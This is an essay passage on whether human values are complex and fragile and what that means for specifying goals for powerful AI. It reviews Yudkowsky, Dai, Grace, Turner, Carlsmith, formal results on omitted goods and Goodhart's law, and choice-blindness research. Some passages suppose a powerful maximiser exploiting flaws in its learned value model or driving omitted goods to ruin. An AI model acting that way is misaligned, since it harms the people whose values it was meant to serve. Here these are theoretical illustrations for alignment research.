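This argument rests on Dai's view that people start with intuitions and need a reason to turn each one into a preference. Most people assume instead that they already have their values and need a reason to drop one.

That standard may be too demanding. Dai said that with sympathy, as with boredom, the longer he thought about it, the less clear it was why he would keep it. Someone who questions pleasure in this way may find no reason to want that either. If she applies the method consistently, she could end up with no values rather than one simple value. To arrive at hedonism, she would have to stop questioning at pleasure and explain why she stopped there.

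Dai claimed only that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that everyone who thinks their own values are simple is mistaken. He didn't claim that human values are simple. A person with a strong intuition that values should be simple will more readily treat borderline motives as mere behaviour, and may have very few values left after reflecting.

In that case, where people end up depends heavily on where they start. One participant in the discussion said he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplification, whereas Dai would begin by weakening his, so they could end up with very different values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a related worry about defining ethical truth as whatever one would think after reflection. He finds such an inquiry suspiciously "unconstrained", since it could veer towards "maximize bricks!", which would then be the right answer by definition. More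 recently, Dai has written that finding the right way to reflect on values would take a breakthrough in our understanding of philosophy itself. Without one, it's hard to be confident about whether proper reflection would simplify people's values.

### Replies to Dai

One of Dai's critics argued that simplicity is rare and that anyone who expects it needs positive evidence. The critic reasoned that minds could have an enormous range of goals, very few of them simple, and that human brains lack the tidy design that would single out one of those few. The critic compared finding a simple summary of everything in a brain to finding all the air molecules in a room gathered in one corner in a regular grid. Another participant answered that some kinds of things, such as much of mathematics, tend to be simple, so the critic still had to show that minds are different.

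The comparison with air works because nothing pushes the molecules into a grid. Regular arrangements are just as rare among the possible arrangements of salt particles, but salt still forms crystals because forces between the particles pull them into place as the water evaporates. Reflection might similarly push values towards simplicity. People who revise their principles often look for ones that cover many cases, and someone who prizes simplicity will look harder. The critic's argument gives a sensible starting assumption about people who don't prize simplicity, but it can't show that someone who does is wrong about herself.

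Another reply was that holding a value often leads people to protect it. A mother deciding which of her values to keep already loves her daughter, so she'll reject any change that would make her stop caring. The wish for varied experiences may survive for the same reason. Someone objected that people also protect many of their beliefs this way, which is no reason to keep those beliefs.

That objection is good if reflection is a way of discovering what is good regardless of anyone's attitudes. But if the question is what a particular person would endorse, then her defending a value is good evidence that she would keep it. This reply works better for some values than for others. Love for one's children seems very secure, while many people would gladly take a pill that stopped them from getting bored. Someone who prefers simplicity can also defend that preference.

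Reflection may also rank motives without discarding any. Funny websites kept distracting a commenter who wanted to write a novel. He approved of the novel more, but he didn't disapprove of the websites, and he was glad to read them after a good day's writing. He had also sometimes decided, on reflection, that the disapproving part of his mind was a prude and that he should have more fun. This describes how most people reflect better than Dai's picture of building preferences from nothing does. If this description is right, reflection could make values longer to describe, because a full account would have to include the ranking as well as the motives.

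### How many choices a simple theory leaves open

Dai's critics also pointed out that even utilitarianism, which looks simple, requires many choices before it determines exactly what to do. Utilitarians must decide whether running the same happy mind on two computers doubles the happiness, and whether, if a program stores its pleasure as a number, a number ten times as large makes the pleasure ten times as valuable. They must also choose between maximising total happiness and average happiness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hedonists also need an account of why pain is bad, so they may need more than one value from the start.

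If the universe already contains infinite happiness, adding a finite amount doesn't change the total, so a rule to maximise the total gives no reason to help anyone. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* explains that switching to the average, or to a broader list of goods, doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith concludes in *On infinite ethics* that the subject "punctures the dream of a simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism", meaning one whose supporters accept whatever strange conclusions follow from it.

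There has been some progress since. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an approach that uses hyperreal numbers, a system in which infinite quantities behave much more like ordinary ones. But it requires choosing an "ultrafilter", roughly a rule for which infinite sets count as large, and nothing determines which one to choose.

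Dai objected that this shows only that every precise set of values is complex, not that human values are much more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure. Dai added that someone drawn to utilitarianism could just try to work out its exact form. A critic replied that utilitarians had made little progress on this in sixty years. Dai answered that until recently they had little reason to be so precise and hadn't identified some of the problems.

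Many of these choices hardly lengthen the description. Choosing between the total and the average takes one binary digit, and twenty such choices take twenty. But the critic who raised these choices said that changing even one leads to dramatically different preferences, so they support fragility more than complexity. Other choices could add far more length. Pain may need a long definition in physical terms, and mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't write one out. So utilitarianism may take longer to describe than it seems to, but nobody knows how long a finished version would be.

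Participants also discussed what someone would have to tell a machine. One thought an AI would need to know a great deal about people to get him a cheeseburger without killing the neighbour's dog for meat. Dai suggested forbidding the machine to let anything of consequence except a cheeseburger cross some boundary. He added that what he really wants might be simpler than the instructions for solving one problem while leaving everything else alone. This seems possible, because someone who wants most of the world to stay as it is may have to describe it, and the world is complicated whatever people value.

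### How much information the genes can hold

The amount of information in DNA limits how complicated innate values can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two binary digits, or bits, to specify, so the genome holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, and recording just one bit about each would take about 16,000 times as much space as the whole genome. Genes therefore can't specify every connection individually and must instead specify how a brain grows and learns. The same genome also has to cover the liver, the bones and the immune system.

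This limit still leaves plenty of room for complex values. One thousandth of the genome is 775,000 bytes, about as much text as a 130,000-word novel. If innate values took up only that much, they would be far too long to call a simple rule. But the limit is a maximum, so they could also take up much less.

The limit doesn't apply to adult values at all, because these also depend on experience. A woman may love the village where she grew up, and her genes contain nothing about that village. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the relationship is roughly

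K(adult values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + c,

where c is the length of a program that works out how a person with those genes develops in those surroundings. The experience term could be very large. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes how animals learn throughout their lives and then die, taking what they learned with them, while the balance of inherited traits shifts only slightly. People can also hand down some of what they learn through language and custom, so they can inherit values that have no counterpart in their DNA.

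### Innate rewards and learned values

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner gave a more specific reason to think that the innate part is compact. He thinks the cortex, the outer part of the brain, probably learns its concepts from scratch. If so, the concept of death has no predictable location or form in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and triggers fear. Turner says the same about thoughts of family, of cheating on a partner or of another person's higher status. Genes could, however, specify a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a feeling of reward, because nerves from the eye arrive at a predictable place.

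Genes could still specify a concept's location if each concept formed in the same place relative to other concepts. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. If caring about others depended on a circuit at a fixed location, people born blind would lack whatever part of that care the circuit provides.

If Turner is right, people can't have a separate innate mechanism for each item on Frankena's list. A love of fairness or adventure would have to develop from a few simple rewards and a lot of learning. That would make the innate part of human values simpler, but adult values might be even harder to describe, because they would depend on the details of each person's life.

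Turner's readers suggested ways around the problem. One was a crude innate circuit that reacts to roughly the right thing early in life, until the brain learns a better concept. Imprinting seems to work like this. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother but occasionally a human.

Another reader noted that animals regulated their need for food long before they had large brains. Genes could therefore set goals through bodily signals such as hunger, and the brain could learn which objects satisfy those goals. This explains an interest in food better than it explains love for one's family, though a child can usually see, hear and smell its relatives.

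Turner has become less confident. In 2022 he put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at 8% and then at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% after researchers developed gradient routing, a way of training an artificial neural network so that chosen kinds of learning happen in chosen parts of it. Genes might similarly guide learning to particular areas of the brain, though he said it wasn't clear that they do.

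*The heritability of human values* (2022) uses evidence from behaviour genetics to challenge shard theory, the account of learned values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Turner has answered similar evidence by pointing out that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, although selection probably didn't build mathematics into our genes. Genes may instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* pointed out that innate rewards can also change with age, since sex drive rises at puberty without being learned.

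Heritability is weak evidence about complexity in any case. A small genetic difference in how strongly people react to punishment could affect many of their values at once. A value that everyone shares could also take pages to describe and have no heritability.

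## What is lost when one value is left out

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a description of human values would lose most of what matters if it left out even one of some values. He imagines three minds, each with nearly all of human values but missing one part.

Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one human value. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. The second knows which feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither, like someone in an experience machine. The third wants everything people want except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure the third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

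These examples aren't equally convincing. Few people would see much value in a universe where nobody experiences anything. Endlessly repeated bliss divides opinion more, since a hedonist would consider it close to ideal.

Some readers find the argument parochial, because a galaxy of beings unlike us could find value in their own goals. Yudkowsky says he would welcome strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such a future will come about only if something wants it and works towards it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to produce a fascinating alien culture, and the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value.

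### Would curiosity arise anyway?

One critic objected that boredom and accurate belief aren't unique to humans. New information and a correct picture of the world help with almost any goal, so a paperclip maximiser would solve mathematical problems, invent technology and study history. The critic thought its life could fill more interesting books than people have ever written.

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this objection in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). Human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing, or of thinking in general, but they do tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time. They value a steady supply of new things to learn for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser would explore only while exploring led to more paperclips. It would do a lot of research at first, then less as the remaining improvements got smaller,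 and it would keep repeating the best method it had found.

Suppose a machine has a million years of work ahead and must stop working while it looks for a better method. A search that will raise its output by 1% is worthwhile if it takes less than about 9,900 years. Once the best remaining improvement is one part in a billion, the search has to take less than nine hours. A person who loves discovery would keep searching long after the gain in output stopped justifying the time.

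This is a good reply about boredom, but accurate belief is different, because a machine needs correct information about the world for as long as it acts in it. That usefulness explains why a machine would have true beliefs about its tools, but not why it would want its friendships to be real. It could keep perfect records of its power supply while filling its experiences with imaginary friends.

The critic claimed only that a paperclip maximiser would probably produce more value than humanity has so far, not that it would produce nearly as much as a machine with human goals. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would be there to be happy about it. If he is wrong about that, they could both be right about the rest, because the value produced could exceed everything in human history and still be a tiny share of a galaxy's potential.

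The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. He argued that many seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they often want a new car or partner for status. Another reader replied that even these lives vary far more than a video game does, and that people would find true repetition unbearable. Both observations seem right, which suggests that a future with much less novelty than Yudkowsky wants could still suit many people, though one with none would suit very few.

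### Dividing nine units among three goods

How much is lost when one good is left out depends on whether goods add or multiply. Suppose someone has nine units of resources to divide among three goods and does best by giving three to each. A machine that is not programmed to value the third good gives 4.5 units to each of the other two and nothing to the third.

| How the goods combine | Value of 3, 3, 3 | Value of 4.5, 4.5, 0 | Share that survives |
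|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Sum of square roots | 5.20 | 4.24 | 82% |
| Plain sum | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The machine makes the same mistake in every row, but the loss depends on how the goods are combined. If the goods are multiplied, the machine loses all the value. If their square roots are added, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the machine loses about a fifth of the value. With a plain sum it loses nothing, because a unit is worth the same whichever good it goes to.

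Human values probably combine in more than one way. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, because without it nobody enjoys anything else. Adventure looks more like a term in a sum, since a life without it can still contain love and music. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that only some omissions would destroy all value.

### Searching among extreme possibilities

The usual general argument for fragility starts from Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, exam results may be a good measure of a school's teaching until the head teacher's salary depends on them.

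In the argument Carlsmith describes, a slightly wrong description of value agrees fairly well with the right one in familiar situations. But a very powerful agent searches a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest on its description. The agreement may break down there, so that a top score is no evidence of true value. We should then expect the agent's choice to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless.

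The argument depends mostly on the third step, and Carlsmith says that someone still has to explain when and why the agreement would break down. Without that explanation, the argument shows that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal could be ruinous, but not that it usually would be.

### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give one explanation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of these attributes and pursues it as far as possible.

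Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one remained above that level, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes.

The lowest level of an omitted attribute may be tolerable, though. The paper's example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement gets about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. The total is about 14.1, or 71% of the best outcome.

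The second theorem covers worse cases. For any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually push total value down to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whenever moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that suitable diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, even when the person's values simply add up.

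So adding up the contributions of different goods doesn't guarantee that leaving one out is safe. If x units of a good contribute 1 − e^(−x) to the sum, splitting the nine units evenly among three goods gives a total of 2.85. If one good is left out but can't fall below zero, the total drops to 1.98, or 69% of the original. But if the machine can push that good down to −5 and spend the five units it gains on the other two, the total falls to about −145.

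Freedom from pain may be a good of this kind. A person without adventure misses something, but a person in agony is far worse off than someone who feels nothing. How much could be lost therefore depends on how bad things can get, as well as on whether the goods add or multiply.

The theorem also assumes that the goal never changes and that the robot pursues it without limit. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, raising the attributes in its goal helps the person. A person can also benefit by revising the goal at regular intervals, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. In the model, combining these two methods leads to the best possible outcome. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a goal is fragile when someone writes it once and can't correct it.

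### How much information a safe goal needs

A more recent result seems to make the problem worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a person would have to tell a very capable machine about her preferences for a fixed goal to be safe. They consider goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their lower bound has the form

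information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability with which the machine could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. For example, suppose the machine must achieve an average value of 0.5, while one with an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the person must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

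Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. In their example, a program runs an electricity grid, and an outcome is a complete record of everything the program will observe. Describing one good outcome might take terabytes. Since that outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, the person also needs to describe millions or billions of alternatives.

The theorem assumes that the machine can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences do allow such inferences, since someone who enjoys dinner with friends on Tuesday would probably enjoy a similar dinner on Wednesday. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argues that the bound would stay very large. But that argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, whereas friends who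 find a restaurant closed on Tuesday can usually have a similar dinner somewhere else.

The result therefore shows that specifying a safe goal takes a lot of information if preferences have very little pattern. Assuming so little pattern comes close to assuming the complexity thesis, so the result can't be much independent evidence for it.

The same paper also limits the case for fragility. It proves a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law": under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about someone's preferences is enough to specify a goal that does some good, as long as the machine pursues it gently. A rough description that may be dangerous when an agent takes it to extremes may therefore be useful when the agent stays close to ordinary behaviour.

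### When more optimisation still helps

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that even extreme optimisation of an imperfect measure can sometimes be good. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. To represent stronger and stronger optimisation, they look only at cases where M exceeds a higher and higher threshold.

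If the true goal G and the error both follow bell curves and G varies more, G keeps rising as the threshold rises. For example, if the two are independent and G has twice the variance of the error, G rises by about two thirds of a unit for each unit added to the threshold. The measure becomes less and less informative about differences among the top options, but those options are still very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

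The result can be very different when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good outcome. In their example, which they constructed so that large errors tend to accompany low values of the true goal, the goal's expected value falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For one version of the error, doubling the threshold cuts that value to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of cases in which further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the tails get heavier.

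Nobody has measured which kind of error a description of human values would have. The thought experiments suggest that at least some errors are huge, because a maximally blissful brain in a tank would score very well under a description that left out contact with reality. We can't determine from the mathematics whether a careful description would contain many such errors.

### How exact a description has to be

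The AI researcher Katja Grace doubted in 2019 that small errors would do so much harm. She pointed out that the standard examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining what someone else might forget. A hundred people working on a description of human values for a hundred years might get quite close. A machine could also learn values from examples, as image generators learn faces. A person describing a face may forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on many pictures rarely makes that kind of mistake, and its faces, though slightly off, still look very much like faces.

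Leaving out a value is a very different mistake from slightly misjudging its importance. Suppose the three goods multiply, which was the worst case in the table, and the machine includes the third good at half its proper weight, maximising x × y × √z. It now allocates 3.6, 3.6 and 1.8 units, which gives a true value of 23.3 out of 27, or 86%. Even when the goods multiply, most of the value survives a fairly large error in weight, although none survives a weight of zero.

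Grace's critics thought the comparison with faces was too optimistic. One said that a powerful maximiser would look for flaws in its own learned picture of value and exploit them. A search for the highest-scoring face, rather than a typical one, may turn up a strange image that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring system. John Wentworth added that nobody has a general way to measure how close two descriptions of value are. Two that seem almost identical to us might be far apart in the terms a machine uses.

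Grace also questioned how quickly mistakes would become permanent. If machines gradually become part of society, people can correct mistakes along the way. Laws and social pressure already restrain, with some success, companies and political movements whose aims don't match what most people want. She thought it an open question whether slightly wrong values would still lead to a wonderful future, even if not the best one imaginable.

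Alex Turner thought Grace and her readers were often arguing about different things. Fragility is how much the result changes when an agent's goals change, so it depends on what the agent does with those goals. The same description of goals may lead to disaster when an agent searches the universe for the highest score, but work well for a "quantiliser", which chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary actions.

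Turner and Wentworth then made the question more precise. In their picture, value is the height of a hill, with the best possible world at the top. A slightly wrong goal leads the agent to a different spot, and how much value is lost depends on how steeply the hill slopes in that direction. Limits on what the agent can do also matter, because they may keep it where the slope is gentle. Turner's point means that whether value is fragile depends on the mistake and the agent. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about what steers the whole future.

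### Human values compared with each other

Carlsmith raised a different problem in 2024. If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future under extreme optimisation, then the differences between people's values should do so too. Some of Carlsmith's friends are content with repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures would seem to lack nearly everything that matters. Even two hedonists with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure might each see the other's ideal universe as a waste.

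Scott Alexander argues that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit the same everyday judgements. But when supporters push these systems to extremes, a utilitarian may want to fill the universe with blissful rats, while a religious believer may want everyone to spend all their time singing hymns.

People might come to agree after enough reflection, and then their present differences would matter less. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still thinks a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees must accept that some differences in values are survivable, and should then explain why a machine's differences wouldn't be. One plausible answer is that humans differ from each other much less than a machine might differ from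 all of them, but this makes fragility depend on the size and kind of the difference, as Grace suspected.

Sharing power might also reduce the danger, since no single agent could then push its own values to the limit everywhere. Carlsmith has found this intuition common but hasn't seen a good argument for it. If one agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, dividing the universe between them doesn't help anyone who wants neither.

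### Values that keep growing with resources

Even if no value is left out or distorted, the resulting future might be surprisingly simple. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagines an alien whose values are as complex as ours, because it has every typical human value and one more. The extra value is a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, and the alien cares about this far more than about anything else. While it can't do this, it behaves almost exactly like a human being. If it passes its values to a very powerful machine, the machine creates a very simple future by filling the universe with orgasmium.

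The alien is relevant to us because Dai suspects that few human values keep growing with resources. If he is right and total value is the sum of the separate values, then in a galaxy, leaving out a value that a small town could satisfy loses almost nothing, but leaving out the one value that can always use more resources may lose almost everything. If a value multiplies the others, as consciousness seems to, it has to stay in the description even if satisfying it takes few resources.

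### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask more broadly how likely we are to get close to the best future if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the very best outcome. They define a "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly great" future as one with at least half that value.

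One way to measure the value of a future is with gambles, setting extinction at zero. If a fifty-fifty gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting some other future for certain, that other future has less than half the value of the best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this future could still miss most of the value that was possible. Its people might mistreat digital minds, or settle only one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives. They might also act on the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. For example, a universe of "happiness machines" would be close to perfect if pleasure were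 the only good, but it would be nearly worthless if autonomy and friendship were essential.

To show how one flaw could matter so much, they suggest modeling the value of a future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures would reach half of that score. If value were instead the average of the same five factors, about 69% of futures would reach half the score of a future at the 99.9th percentile. The model illustrates how rare very good futures could be, but they are rare in it mostly because it multiplies the factors rather than averaging them.

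Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that doesn't depend on multiplying. They suppose that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A society that used all the galaxies could still fall far short, because the best use of resources may be far better than nearly all the others.

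Forethought argues that putting an upper limit on value does not usually avoid this conclusion, because most views with a limit are still demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may be vast or infinite, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, tiny amounts of bad can stop a future from being mostly great. In one version, using one part in 10^22 of resources for something bad is enough. A limited view that adds good and bad together can be less demanding, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has other serious problems.

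Many of these demanding views are simple. For example, someone who only wants as much pleasure as possible would see a galaxy of varied human lives as a terrible waste if the same matter could support far more pleasure. The fact that few outcomes would count as good is therefore not evidence that values are complex.

Measuring every future against the best one can also be misleading. In a discussion of the essay, Moorhouse warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value may sound barren, though it could be far better than the world today. Grace's question about a slightly wrong set of values raises a similar point, since a future can fall short of the best and still be wonderful. The essay's arguments mostly support the verdict "less than half of what was possible", which is much less bad than "almost nothing of worth".

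We can also use the gambles to test what people value now. If common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best future, we should be willing to give it up for a fifty-fifty chance of the best future or extinction. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, we should give it up even for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Most people would surely refuse, which suggests that their present values are more easily satisfied than those views allow. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They also consider only moral views that can rank every pair of prospects consistently, and many people may not have preferences like that.

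## Measuring human values in experiments and surveys

Thought experiments and imagined gambles rely on people knowing what they want and why. Psychologists have tested whether people know this, and have tried to count human values by scanning brains, handing out questionnaires and reading accounts of other cultures. This research is mostly about people's present motives.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including what they said in an interview afterwards raises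 the figure to at most 26%. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness".

Participants explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others must have been giving their original reason, since they praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the experiment as evidence that people don't know their own desires. Their example of an invented reason is also a remark about a smile, but in their version the participant chose the solemn woman and was handed the smiling one.

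Other researchers have found the same effect. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards.

But people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs and each faced eight swaps. They pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 84%. Their pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even on trials where they didn't mention it.

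Once people know about the swaps, they might work out which pairs were swapped by considering what they would have chosen. However, 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changes when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special. Of the ten participants who never objected during the task, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Social pressure also seems to matter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

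The computer task gave people more swaps to notice and five seconds to look at each wrong picture, so it doesn't show that Johansson's participants noticed as many swaps, but it does make the 13% a poor estimate of how often people notice. Even so, eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. People can evidently produce a plausible reason on request, so it makes sense to be cautious about explanations such as "reality matters in itself" in the experience machine studies.

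None of this shows how many things people value, because someone with a single motive could misreport it as easily as someone with fifty. The experiments also involved quick choices between strangers' faces, and people seem much less likely to miss a switch involving someone they love.

### Smells, clean hands and moral judgement

Muehlhauser and Helm extend the argument to morality. They describe a patient whose brain hemispheres were disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere alone, he got up and left. He said he wanted a drink from the fridge, an explanation that came from his left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the word. They suggest that people often invent reasons for their moral judgements in a similar way. They also say that irrelevant things significantly affect these judgements, including the smell of fresh bread, a faint trace of fart spray and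 feeling clean.

These last findings are much weaker than they seemed in 2012. In 2008, Simone Schnall and two colleagues reported that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after thinking about cleanliness or washing their hands. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both experiments in 2014 with the original materials, using 208 and 126 people instead of about 40 in each, and found no effect. The cleanliness study that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, by Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues, had found the opposite of Schnall's result, that feeling clean makes people judge more harshly.

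The evidence about disgust is also poor. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies in 2015 and found that disgust made moral judgements very slightly harsher on average. The effect was strongest for smells and tastes, but the overall effect disappeared once they adjusted for unpublished studies with negative results. The paper that Muehlhauser and Helm cite for pleasant smells measured how well people performed tasks and how willing they were to help, rather than moral judgements.

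The complexity thesis is only slightly weaker without this evidence. If a smell did change people's verdicts, most of them would call that an error and wouldn't want it in a description of their values.

### Wanting, liking and habit

Brain research can test whether people are moved only by pleasure. According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), different brain circuits produce "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Wanting depends on large, robust systems that include the brain chemical dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems and not on dopamine.

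Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found one of the places in the brain that can increase liking. They ran sugar water into rats' mouths and counted the tongue movements and paw licks that rats make when something tastes good. Three drugs each increased these reactions when injected into one small part of the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives signals about smell. None did so in a neighbouring part, where one drug slightly reduced the reactions. These "hotspots" for liking lie inside the larger circuits for wanting, so liking and wanting are closely connected.

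In humans, too, wanting can change without liking changing. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine made people want a food or drug less without making them like it less. But according to the review, such cases are exceptions, which often result from interfering with dopamine or from conditions such as addiction.

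If pleasure is the only motive, it is hard to explain why someone would crave a drug she no longer enjoys. A hedonist could still hold that only pleasure is good for her, and dismiss the craving as a symptom. The research also separates two brain processes, wanting and liking, rather than two kinds of goods, since people can both want and like the same slice of cake.

Choices also seem to come from more than one system. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the standard view that one system plans using knowledge of how a task works, while another repeats responses that were rewarded before. A man who has moved house may plan to drive to his new home but turn towards the old one out of habit.

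Muehlhauser and Helm cite these two systems as evidence that human values are complex, but also suggest that they could explain why people choose inconsistently. Each person's planning system might contain a fairly consistent set of preferences that habit often overrides. If so, removing the influence of habit would make people's values simpler to describe, even if the way they choose is complex.

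It is also uncertain how well researchers can separate the two systems. They often use a "two-step task", in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second stage. A person who plans takes an unusual transition into account when deciding whether to repeat the first choice, whereas a person acting from habit repeats it if it led to a reward. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* points out that performance depends heavily on the instructions, and that the responses researchers count as habitual may not be real habits.

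### A common scale for choosing

Other brain research seems to support a simpler picture. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from thirteen brain-scanning studies and concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, represents the value of different kinds of rewards on a common scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews later evidence for the same view. Activity in this region and in the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain, rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. It also helps predict how much of one good people will trade for another.

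Sripada adds that it's hard to see how people could manage otherwise. Someone choosing a job has to weigh pay against free time and safety, and storing a separate rule for every possible trade-off would be very inefficient. When the planning and habit systems disagree, the brain may not be able to compare their recommendations directly. Sripada argues that it can still compare each system's past performance and the effort it requires, then follow the better one.

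The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that no single scale covers everything. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but they say no further scale determines whether a 22-point lead in citations outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching.

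The amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, and adding a third option can reverse their preference between two others. These inconsistencies would be surprising if everyone had a fixed scale for comparing goods, but they are easy to explain if the standard people apply changes with the situation.

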